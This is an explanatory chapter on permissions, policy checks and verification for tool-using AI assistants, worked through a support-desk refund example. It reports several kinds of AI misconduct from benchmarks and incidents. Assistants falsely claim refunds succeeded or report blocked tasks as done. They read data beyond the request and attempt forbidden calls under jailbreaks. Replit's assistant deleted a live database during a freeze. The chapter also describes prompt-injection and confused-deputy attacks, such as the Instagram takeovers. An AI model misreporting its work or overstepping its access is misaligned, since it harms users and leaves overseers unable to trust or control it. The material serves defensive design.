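Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program compared the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should have reached. In airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed conversations ended with the assistant claiming success, or about one in ten of all conversations in those fields. One assistant announced a refund of $686 that was not in the database. Across all tasks, the share of failed conversations that ended with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

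Advani identified claims of success by phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully". A person agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 100, but the method does not check each claimed action. A refund of the wrong amount could count as a false success even though money had moved.

In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended this way. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the outcome independently, for example on their own device, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only one such field and 15 cases.

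A subtler error is to report a requested action as completed. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a customer repays a loan and the bank must release its claim on the title. In one attempt, the assistant told the customer that the claim "has been released", although it had only asked another department to release it. A reviewer in the scenario had approved the wording, but that approval did not show that the department had acted. Likewise, a record that a support assistant requested a refund is not evidence that the refund was paid.

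Users report similar problems outside benchmarks. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the user reports described an assistant misstating what it had done. These complaints can't show how often assistants make this error, because users rarely post about tasks that go well.

### What the host application can do

*Typed statuses* separate results that would otherwise look alike. `list_refunds` could report `complete`, `empty`, `partial` or `failed`, along with the number of refunds returned and the number that exist:

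```json
{ "call_id": "call_2", "status": "partial", "returned": 2, "total": 3 }
```

The function should report `empty` only after the query has run for a customer number that exists, since a query for an invented identifier also finds nothing, as at the bonding station. For reads, the host application can retry after a timeout and collect all the pages before passing anything to the model. If `issue_refund` times out, the status should be `unknown`, because the payment may have gone through. Sethi and colleagues leave a direct test to future work, but their results suggest that clear statuses would prevent many fabrications. Statuses also cannot reveal a fault that the function fails to detect, such as a batch of refunds missing from the database.

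*Inserting figures by code* prevents errors in addition and transcription. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder for the total, and the host application calculates the amount and inserts it. Confirmations can work the same way, with the words "refund paid" appearing only when the payment system has returned a success. The surrounding sentence can still be wrong, for instance by describing October's total as the total for the year. Developers also have to anticipate which figures people will ask for.

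*Links from each claim to its result* let the manager open the three refunds behind the total. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that creates a signed receipt for every call and extracts facts such as names, counts and prices from the result. The system then checks the model's claims against those facts. A claim fails if it cites a nonexistent receipt, or if it reports five results when the receipt records three. Developers must define which facts to extract for each function. A valid link shows where a figure came from, but it doesn't show that the lookup covered the whole question.

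An *explicit "could not be determined"* gives the model an acceptable way to end without a figure. The message should name the cause, such as a refund lookup that timed out, so that the manager knows whether to try again. A platform should also test this option when the function call returns good results, because an assistant that gives up too readily is of little use.

A *check of the answer against the trace* can catch what the other measures miss, but a crude version does badly. Gurram tried withholding any answer that contained a number found in no result. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. These percentages rest on a rough word-matching score, but the rule clearly did badly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as figures. It would also reject the correct answer about Northwind,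 because $1,625.50 is the sum of the refunds and appears in no result. A usable check has to recognise dates and repeat the permitted calculations.

Having another model read the finished conversation cannot easily replace checking the records. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as proof of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. The classifier is useful for choosing conversations for a person to examine, but confirming a claimed refund requires checking the payment records.

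A check that accurately compares the answer with the trace will still pass an answer that correctly reports the wrong record. When Gurram's software swapped an argument in the first call, the models failed 286 of the 516 tasks they had solved without the swap. In 135 of those 286 tasks, the models never repeated the call correctly and gave values that the right result did not support. To catch this error at the support desk, the check must also compare the customer number in the call with the customer the manager chose.

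## Whose permissions should the assistant use, and how broad should they be?

Even when the assistant picks the right customer, the person asking may not be allowed to see that customer's refunds. Suppose a trainee at the support desk handles only European customers and asks the manager's question, "How much did we refund to Northwind in October?" Northwind is an American customer. Whether the trainee learns the total depends on whose credential `list_refunds` runs under.

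### Three arrangements

With a *shared service account*, the assistant uses one credential for everybody, so the credential has to cover whatever the most senior user might ask. With *delegated authority*, the assistant acts with the rights of the person asking. The third arrangement gives the assistant *its own identity*, and a call runs only if both the assistant and the person asking may make it. Suppose that this identity may read customers and refunds but may not pay or send anything:

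| Arrangement | The trainee asks about Northwind | The assistant calls `issue_refund` in the manager's session |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The trainee sees the total | The payment goes through |
| Delegated authority | The lookup fails | The payment goes through if the manager may pay refunds |
| Own identity, combined with the user's rights | The lookup fails | The payment fails |

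The shared account is the easiest to build, but the trainee's limits then exist only as an instruction to the model. Delegated authority enforces those limits in the database, but it also lets the assistant do everything the manager can, including making payments, which it doesn't need to do to answer a question about October's total. The third arrangement prevents those payments because it allows only the calls that both sets of rights permit.

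Microsoft's security guidance on AI agents recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a reused service account. When several assistants share secrets, it is hard to tell which of them acted and slow to cut one off. The guidance also describes how rights grow unnoticed. A team gives its assistant a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants a write role wider than the new task requires. This is vendor advice without measurements, but the support desk could easily repeat the pattern by adding `issue_refund` to an assistant that began with lookups.

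Some jobs run without a person requesting them. If the assistant compiles a refund summary every night, only the permissions of its own identity limit what it can read. The platform should give that job an identity with narrow permissions and also control who receives the summary. Otherwise, a trainee could read information in the summary that they aren't allowed to look up directly.

### The confused deputy

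A shared account can turn the assistant into a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its broad rights at the prompting of someone who lacks them. The trainee can cause this with an honest question, and an attacker can cause it on purpose. In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The assistant could reset passwords and change the email address on an account, which the strangers could not do themselves. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog that called the case a textbook confused deputy.

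The abuse began around 17 April (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*), and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026). The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people affected. Fewer accounts may have been hijacked, because Meta's count can include owners who reset their own passwords (SecurityWeek, *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*).

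Accounts of the cause differ. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a threat researcher who compares the assistant to a human support worker whom a caller talks into granting access, and The Decoder treats the case as a prompt injection. In its breach notice, which Whittaker quotes, Meta blames ordinary code. It says the tool "functioned as intended", but a separate code path did not verify that the email address the requester supplied matched the one on the account, so the system sent password reset links to strangers. A more sceptical model might have refused some of these requests, but comparing the two addresses takes one line of code and gives the same result however persuasive the requester is.

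Delegated authority would not have solved the problem in this case, because people recovering an account can't sign in, so they have no authority to delegate. Such functions must have the check built in. A platform could design the reset function to accept no address from the model and send its link only to the address already on file.

### Scopes, tokens and rows

Users usually delegate authority over an outside service, such as a calendar, to an assistant through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without having the user's password. The user signs in to the service and approves the access the application requests. The service then issues an access token, which the application attaches to its calls. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading calendar events.

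A short-lived token limits how long a mistake or theft can do harm. If a token expires after fifteen minutes, someone who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. The expiry does not limit what the assistant does during those fifteen minutes. Microsoft advises keeping the assistant's standing role minimal and adding higher rights only for the length of one task. Like the Model Context Protocol, it also recommends that every service recheck the caller's rights on each call.

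Scopes control which functions an assistant may call, but usually not which records come back. A scope for reading refunds covers every customer's refunds, so it would not stop the trainee. That takes *row-level filtering*, in which the database adds a condition to every query. Here the last two lines come from the database's own rules:

```sql
SELECT date, amount FROM refunds
WHERE customer_id = 'C-1042'
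  AND date BETWEEN '2025-10-01' AND '2025-10-31'
  AND region IN (SELECT region FROM staff_regions
                 WHERE staff_id = :signed_in_user)
```

The host application fills in `:signed_in_user` from the login. If the model supplied that value, anyone who could influence the model could use a colleague's permissions.

Row-level filtering can also produce a false answer. The trainee's query returns no rows, which the assistant may report as no refunds. `list_refunds` therefore needs a further status, such as `not_permitted`. Where even the existence of a record is confidential, the assistant can say that it found nothing among the records the trainee may see, and give the same reply whether or not others exist.

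Even the narrowest scope that covers a request often permits far more than the request needs. Service developers define scopes in advance for every application that may connect, so they bundle functions together. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 functions and 10 scopes in Gmail, and 81 functions and 5 scopes in Google's cloud storage. In the paper's tests, the least permission that covered a request allowed about 30 functions on average. A platform that writes its own functions can avoid this by defining one scope for each function.

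Applications can also request more scopes than their functions use. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connecting to outside services with the least permissions their listed functions needed. They found six connections with excess rights:

| Connection | Functions allowed by the requested scopes | Functions allowed by the least sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
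| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT described its Gmail and calendar connections as read-only, but the scopes it requested allowed it to change and delete emails and events. For Google Drive, the excess access came from an optional scope. These results are from 2025, and the companies may have changed the scopes they request since then.

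### How MiniScope finds the least permission

MiniScope is a program that sits between an assistant and the services it uses. It works out the minimum permissions each task needs, without relying on a model to judge what is necessary.

It begins by *grouping the calls*. From each service's public documentation, it records which functions every OAuth scope permits. An invented billing service might have these scopes:

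| Scope | Functions it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `customers.read` | `find_customer`, `list_addresses` | 2 |
| `refunds.read` | `list_refunds`, `list_chargebacks` | 2 |
| `billing.read` | `find_customer`, `list_refunds`, `list_invoices` | 3 |
| `support.read` | all five of these functions | 5 |

Next, MiniScope *derives a hierarchy*. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope ranks it above the other and treats it as more sensitive. Here `support.read` ranks above the other three. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading public events but permits fewer functions.

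The assistant then submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope *finds the least permission* that covers them. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it permits. MiniScope chooses a set of scopes with the lowest total cost, on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call:

```text
minimise     Σ cost(s) · x(s)              over all scopes s
subject to   Σ x(s) ≥ 1                    for each planned call, over the scopes that permit it
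             x(s) = 1 if MiniScope chooses s, otherwise 0
```

The plan for the Northwind question contains `find_customer` and `list_refunds`. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately gives `customers.read` and `refunds.read`, with a total weight of 4. MiniScope chooses `billing.read` instead because it covers both calls with a weight of 3. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions can run under scopes from different branches of its hierarchy.

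If the plan needs a scope that the user has not granted, MiniScope prompts the user for it, as a phone does when an app requests camera access. The user can allow the scope always, once or for the session, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the assistant only a session token. It checks every call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential if the call passes. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to add a deletion to its plan, the user sees a new permission request and can refuse.

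Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 functions. A language model wrote about 2,600 requests because real users' requests were not publicly available. Some requests needed one function, others needed several functions from one service, and 170 needed functions from several services.

An evaluation compared MiniScope with an assistant that had no permission checks, one that needed separate permission for each function, and one that had a second language model choose the scopes. When choosing scopes, the three commercial models chose the least permission needed in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20–34%. GPT 5 did best. On requests across several services, the scopes it chose allowed 1.12 times as many functions as MiniScope's.

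MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time according to the paper's abstract, or 1–7% according to its introduction. For requests across several services, the average time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.50 seconds when a model chose the scopes. These times exclude how long users take to answer permission requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a permission prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model played the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many prompts as asking permission for each function separately, but a simulation can't show whether people would read the prompts.

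Which scope counts as "least" depends on how scopes are measured. Counting functions ranks a scope that only deletes records lower than one that reads three harmless lists. MiniScope accepts other measures, and a support desk would want to weight payments far above lookups. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the assistant does within a granted scope. Once the manager has granted `billing.read`, MiniScope lets the assistant read the invoices, or the refunds of a different customer.

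### From a person's choice to an enforced rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposals, including MiniScope, for how users can set an assistant's permissions. It divides the work into three stages: somebody specifies what the assistant may do, the system derives an internal rule from that, and something enforces the rule when the assistant acts. At the support desk, the manager might write "Look up refunds, but don't pay any". The system would have to turn this into a rule that permits `list_refunds`, and the host application would have to reject `issue_refund`.

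For *specifying*, six proposals let users write in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices like those on a phone. Three use labels for private and public data, and three more let users write structured rules or code. Five give the user no way to specify anything and predict the permissions instead. (The numbers add up to 22 because one proposal offers two methods.)

In *deriving* the rule, nine proposals use the user's choice exactly as given, and two, including MiniScope, translate it by a fixed procedure. Four have a model translate what the user wrote. Seven have a model predict the permissions, for example from the request itself. (One proposal offers three of these methods, and another keeps no internal rule at all.)

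Twelve proposals *enforce* the rule with ordinary code, which gives the same result each time. Others rely on a model to judge compliance or to write the enforcing code. At least three proposals use a model to predict the permissions and then enforce the prediction with code. The code cannot correct a wrong prediction, so if the model wrongly predicts that the manager wants to pay refunds, the code will permit refunds every time.

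Michael and Roesner found no proposal that combines little effort for the user, a formally defined rule and enforcement by code. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four relied at least partly on asking the user about actions as they came up. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Claude had a "Needs approval" setting for each function, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking even when that setting was on. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, an old session kept its access to a folder when they reopened it. They couldn't inspect the products' code, and the companies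 may have changed this behaviour since.

Most of this work concerns an assistant that serves one person who owns the data. A support desk has many users, and its administrators decide what each of them may see. Michael and Roesner note that a customer-service assistant must not let any one user's wishes determine its permissions, and they cite the Meta case. A user's settings should therefore only narrow what the administrators allow. For example, the manager can forbid the assistant to pay refunds in her name, but the trainee can't give it access to American customers.

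### Reading more than the question needs

Even when the manager is allowed to see everything about Northwind, the assistant can overreach by reading Northwind's emails and invoices after looking up the total. All of these calls pass the permission check.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The benchmark covers banking, healthcare, online shopping, email and calendars, staff records, smart homes, travel and social media. Each field has six functions that return personal data and 90 test requests, called episodes, of which 30 are precise, 30 moderately specific and 30 vague. Two people marked the functions needed for 240 requests, reading the words literally and choosing the smaller set when in doubt. They agreed on 91% of the sets before discussing the rest. Zhang and colleagues then reworded these requests to obtain the full 720 and kept the same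 needed functions for each version.

The main measure is the *scope inflation ratio*:

```text
scope inflation ratio = |called| / |needed|
```

The Northwind question needs two functions. If the assistant calls those two and also reads the emails and invoices, the ratio is 4/2, or 2.0. A ratio of 1.0 can still hide an error, because the assistant may have called one unnecessary function and omitted a needed one. The table therefore also gives the share of needed functions that each model called:

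| Model | Scope inflation ratio | Needed functions called |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 | 97% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 | 96% |

On average, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio partly because it left out a fifth of the needed calls. The list contains no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so these figures are weak evidence about assistants built on them. The ratio also varied by field, averaging 1.47 for online shopping, the closest to a support desk, and 2.37 for smart homes.

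The wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no unnecessary calls, while vague ones produced a ratio of about 2.7. Half of the unnecessary calls looked up data closely related to the request. When asked for "an update on my finances", one assistant fetched the current-account balance, savings, transactions, cards and account details. The benchmark counts only the current-account balance as needed, so the ratio was 5.0.

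### Why an extra call can look worthwhile

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a choice between two risks. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that a function is needed. If the model skips the function, its expected cost is p times the cost of omitting a needed call. If it makes the call, its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an unnecessary one. Calling is the better choice when

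```text
p · (cost of omission)  >  (1 − p) · (cost of an unnecessary call)
```

Dividing both sides by the cost of an unnecessary call, and writing r for the cost of omission over that cost, gives p · r > 1 − p. Rearranged, the model should make the call when

```text
p > 1 / (1 + r)
```

Suppose the manager asks "How are things with Northwind?" and the model estimates a 20% chance that the answer requires the customer's emails. If an incomplete answer and an unnecessary lookup are equally bad, r is 1, the threshold is 50%, and the model doesn't read the emails. If an incomplete answer is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% and the model reads them.

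The explanation leads to three predictions, and the results fit all of them. Vaguer requests led to more unnecessary calls. Making more functions available also led to more unnecessary calls, but with diminishing effect, as the ratio rose until there were 24 functions and then stayed near 2.0. Changing the randomness of the model's output made no measurable difference. Still, nobody has measured r inside a model, and Zhang and colleagues present the formula as a way to interpret the results, not as a proven mechanism. The formula also counts every unnecessary call as equally harmful, although reading a medical record is worse than reading a delivery date.

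In a separate test, the extra functions came from the same field as the request, and the ratio reached 3.60 with ten functions and about 4.2 with fifteen or twenty. This test used only two models and left out the precise requests, so its ratios are not comparable with the main results. But it suggests that withholding functions related to the question helps a support desk more than withholding unrelated ones.

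### Permission lists and self-filtering

Zhang and colleagues tried five instructions in the prompt, with these averages over the seven models:

| Instruction | Scope inflation ratio | Needed functions called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the functions on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data | 1.18 | 86% |
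| State the user's request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is unclear | 1.09 | 74% |

Only the list of exactly the needed functions reduced unnecessary calls without losing needed ones, but someone has to know those functions in advance to write it. When the list contained a few extra functions, the models made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion to the number of extras.

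For questions it can foresee, a support desk can list exactly which functions the assistant may call. If the manager presses a "Refund total" button, the session needs only `find_customer` and `list_refunds`, and the host application can reject every other call in code. Questions typed freely need a broader list. Leaving `issue_refund` and `send_message` off that list still prevents the most harmful calls, but does little to stop the assistant from reading data it doesn't need.

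For requests without a list, Zhang and colleagues propose SelfAudit, in which the model filters its own plan. It lists the calls it intends to make, cites the words of the request that justify each one, and removes the calls it can't justify. They tested the parts separately on four models, using only moderate and vague requests. The privacy score in this table adds up the kinds of personal data that the unnecessary calls returned:

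| Steps | Scope inflation ratio | Privacy score | Needed functions called |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 2.26 | 94% |
| Justify only | 2.42 | 2.46 | 96% |
| Remove only | 1.74 | 1.43 | 91% |
| Justify and remove | 1.68 | 1.29 | 89% |

The full method cut the privacy score by 43% and the ratio by 26%, but it also lost some needed calls. Asking only for justifications made things worse, because the models justified almost everything they had planned. The ratio fell by 24% with a single sentence telling the model to call only what the user's exact words required, so a platform should try that before building the longer procedure.

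Self-filtering works least well on vague requests, which need it most. Asked for "the latest on my social media", one model kept four of its five planned calls, since "latest" could describe posts, messages or followers. With DeepSeek-v3, the method increased the number of unnecessary calls, apparently because the longer prompt led the model to call more functions overall. The same model plans the calls and reviews them, so the method can't replace a limit enforced in code.

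### Would the user have wanted the extra data?

Reading a request literally makes the score reproducible, but people often want more than they ask for. Someone who asks for an update on their finances probably wants to know about their savings. The benchmark also uses a precise version of each vague request to decide which functions are needed, so it counts some reasonable interpretations as excess, which accounts for part of the 2.7.

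Zhang and colleagues asked people to imagine they had made the request and to judge 340 of the unnecessary calls. They did not want 71.2% of the calls, were neutral about 17.0% and wanted 11.8%. They wanted none of the calls that followed precise requests and 15.6% of those that followed vague ones. Most of the calls were therefore excessive even by the more generous standard of whether people wanted them. However, the participants were judging the use of somebody else's data in an imagined situation, and a support manager in a hurry might welcome more of the calls.

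The right limits also depend on more than what the user wants. A hospital may have to forbid an unnecessary look at a patient's record even if the doctor would find it convenient, while a shop may accept some parcel lookups that the user hasn't asked for. For a vague question such as "How are things with Northwind?", the assistant can ask what the manager means, or answer from the refunds and offer to read the emails next. The table shows only 74% of needed functions called when the assistant asks, but the benchmark had no second turn and counted every question to the user as a failure to call anything.

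## Which limits can code enforce on each call?

Code can enforce any limit that it can check using the call, the signed-in user and the records of earlier calls. It can compare a refund with a maximum, look up who owns an order, or count today's payments. A developer can also write such limits into the prompt, for example "Never refund more than $100 without asking". That makes a larger refund less likely, but if the limit is only in the prompt and the model writes the call anyway, the host application runs it.

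### A policy check for refunds

A policy check runs between the model and the function. The host application gives the check the function's name, the arguments, the user's identity and the state of the session, and the check decides whether to run the call, hold it for a person or refuse it. *Agentao* (2026), a design for assistants that run inside other software, applies fixed safety rules, then restrictions for the current task, then general rules, so a broad permission can't override a narrow ban.

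The check can also run in a gateway that calls pass through. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Agent 365 checks calls to registered servers at a gateway, while Microsoft's Foundry checks both the call and the result inside its own service. A gateway can check only the calls routed through it, so a function that the assistant can reach another way needs its own check.

For `issue_refund`, the support desk might write:

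```text
run the refund if
    the amount is at most $100
    and the user has opened this order in the current session
    and the assistant has attempted fewer than 3 refunds for this user today
otherwise hold the refund and ask for approval
```

Here are three calls, each from a different day:

| Call | Earlier attempts that day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $85.50 on order 8841, which the manager has open | 0 | Runs |
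| $60.00 on order 8814, which nobody has opened | 1 | Held, because the order is not open |
| $95.00 on order 8841, which the manager has open | 3 | Held, because it is the fourth refund |

The third call is the last in a series. The manager wanted to refund $380, and the assistant split the sum into four payments of $95. Each payment is under the $100 limit, and the daily limit stops only the fourth, after the assistant has refunded $285. A cap of $100 on the total refunded per order would stop the second payment.

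The platform has to store the refund count in its database, because a count kept in the session would return to zero whenever the manager opened a new chat. The host application must also check refunds one at a time. A single reply from the model can contain four refund calls, and if the application checked them simultaneously, each check could find a count of zero.

Reads need limits too. Answering a question about Northwind never requires looking up 200 customers, so the host application could pause any session that looks up more than 20.

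### Does the check add anything to a good prompt?

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated functions in fields such as finance, law and staff records, then asked for data that the rules prohibited. Five of every seven scenarios used a jailbreak, which is text designed to talk a model out of its restrictions. The models worked with a neutral prompt, a prompt that told them to verify authorization before any call, or a prompt that encouraged them to call functions freely. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

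| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The safety prompt helped every model, but GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in 27% of runs with it. Claude's lead came mostly from making no calls in 74% of its neutral runs. DeepSeek's odd result likewise came from making fewer calls of every kind with the encouraging prompt. These rates were measured with mostly hostile users, on models that now have successors, so they don't predict how often a manager's ordinary question would lead to a forbidden call.

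The models' final answers were also a poor guide to their actions. In 219 runs with the safety prompt, about 5% of the total, the model refused the request in its final answer after it had already attempted the forbidden call. With the encouraging prompt, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals followed such an attempt. Some of these models may have looked up the data and then decided to withhold it, but that would still be an unauthorized read. A call to `issue_refund` would send the money before the refusal appeared.

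Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario in three modes. *Unmonitored* mode had no check. *Observe* mode logged violations but let every call run. *Enforce* mode blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. The enforcement software was Cartagena's own.

With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the share of runs with both a forbidden call and personal data in the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not measurably reduce attempts at forbidden calls, but the comparison could hardly have shown a reduction, because the first sign of the check a model received was a refused call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

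One run shows why a developer shouldn't assume that the model will be cautious. Claude identified a jailbreak in its reasoning, but proposed to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission and requested four production secrets. The check blocked the requests, which would have succeeded in unmonitored mode.

Observe mode is useful for introducing new rules, because it shows a platform what they would block before they block anything. In the experiment, the rules flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate runs (3.8%), and 92 of the flagged runs were DeepSeek's. In one, DeepSeek had already found the setting the user asked for, then made a second call that returned the whole configuration. Flagging that run seems reasonable, even though it counts as a false alarm.

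After a refusal, some models also retried through other functions or reported the blocked task as complete, although Cartagena and Teixeira did not measure how often this happened. The host application should therefore tell the user itself when it has held or refused a call.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

Checks that look at one call at a time miss risks that arise from combining calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can refuse network access after the assistant has read sensitive local data, even if the task permits each step separately. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes keeping a record of the most sensitive data a session has accessed. Later reads can tighten the resulting restrictions but never relax them. At the support desk, a session that has read Northwind's refunds might then be allowed to send messages only to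 Northwind.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to procedures with several steps. Code stores the current step, so the system doesn't depend on the model's memory of the conversation. In the version tested, the software removed the first record-changing call that the current step did not authorize in each user turn. A model then generated advice for the assistant on how to correct its course.

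*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing permissions that calls use up, and a program that enforces them. In the main example, an assistant may send Alice a public summary of a private report only once. The developer declares the effects of each function, such as sending a message to a given address. When the assistant proposes the message, the program checks that the text is public and comes from the summarizing function. It compares the recipient with the address that a designated directory lookup returned. It then looks for a matching permission in two lists, one for the user and one for the application, and deducts the call from both before the mail function runs.

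A failed attempt still uses up the permission, because a message that appears to have failed may have gone out. Likewise, a refund that times out would count towards the support desk's limit of three. The program can also require a person's approval, which covers one exact call and works once. If the assistant edits the message after approval, it needs a new one.

When quotas overlap, widening one permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. The assistant can delete A and then B. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. The program counts each deletion against the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the wider permission and the assistant can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, if somebody restores the file in between.

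Agenra includes a test for policy changes. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions, and the test certified all 21 that kept the existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The test checks only that existing workflows still work, so it certified a revision that raised the limit on messages to Alice from one to two.

The enforcing core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. The proofs establish that finite quotas are never exceeded, that both lists cover every permitted effect and that no approval works twice. They rest on several assumptions:

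- Each function does only what its declaration states.
- Nobody can alter the monitor or call a function without going through it.
- The software handles one call at a time.
- The Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core is correct.

The first assumption is easy to break. In one test, the declaration for a function that acted on several items listed too few effects, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

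The proofs also can't show that a rule is missing. An earlier version of the report policy required the message to be public but did not require it to be the summary. That version would have allowed five messages that models had proposed in the trials, which contained other public text instead of the summary. A new rule rejected all five.

In a live test with planted instructions, an assistant running on the open model Qwen sent out the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none of the runs with Agenra. The researchers' simpler, hand-written check also stopped every case. Ordinary code is probably enough for the three refund rules above. A language like Agenra is more useful for a platform with many overlapping quotas that change often.

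### Rules written for one request

Permanent rules have to allow every function that any question might need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) derives narrower rules from each request. Before the assistant reads any data, a model uses the request and the list of functions to write a plan, called an intent graph. For the Northwind question, the plan might contain `find_customer` followed by `list_refunds`, with the dates limited to October. An instruction planted in a customer's note can't change the plan, because the planning model never receives the note.

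Ordinary code then checks each call in a few microseconds:

- The *order check* blocks a function that is missing from the plan or whose earlier steps are incomplete.
- The *scope check* flags arguments outside the plan's limits, such as dates in September.
- The *taint check* flags a call that reuses text from another call that failed a check within the previous 30 seconds.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, web pages and other data. On 76 test tasks, the full audit reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%. It also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The next table uses a slightly different measure of attack success, which ignores malicious lookups and counts an attack as successful if the first harmful step got through. In the table, every blocked call also counts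 as flagged.

| Checks applied | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Functions in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Functions and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit, including order and taint | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Functions and arguments, with reads of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

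The list of functions provides most of the protection. Adding order and taint checks stops few additional attacks but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call. Many false alarms occur because the plan is wrong. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a function that the plan left out, and a vague question such as "How are things with Northwind?" would be even harder to plan for.

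Exempting reads works well against attacks, since an attacker usually gains nothing until the assistant sends or changes something. But it would not stop the assistant from reading Northwind's emails when the manager asked only about refunds. Some reads can also send data out. When Shavit exempted a function that fetches web pages, the share of attacks that succeeded against the full audit with exempt reads rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can contain stolen data.

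A simpler method, AgentDojo's built-in filter, came close. A model picks the relevant functions before the assistant starts. This reduced successful attacks to 6.5%, and the assistant completed about as many harmless tasks as without the filter. That result comes from live runs, whereas a replay relies on the assumption that the assistant gives up after a blocked call. A replay therefore overstates protection and may overstate the number of lost tasks.

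This attack is also less of a threat to newer models. When Shavit tried it on GPT-5.2 without any defence, the model followed none of the planted instructions in 20 runs. That left nothing for the audit to improve, so its value for current models is unknown.

### Limiting the damage

In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the assistant to build an application. The deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes at the time, giving eleven warnings in capital letters. The test and live versions of the application shared one database, so the assistant could reach the live records while working on the test version.

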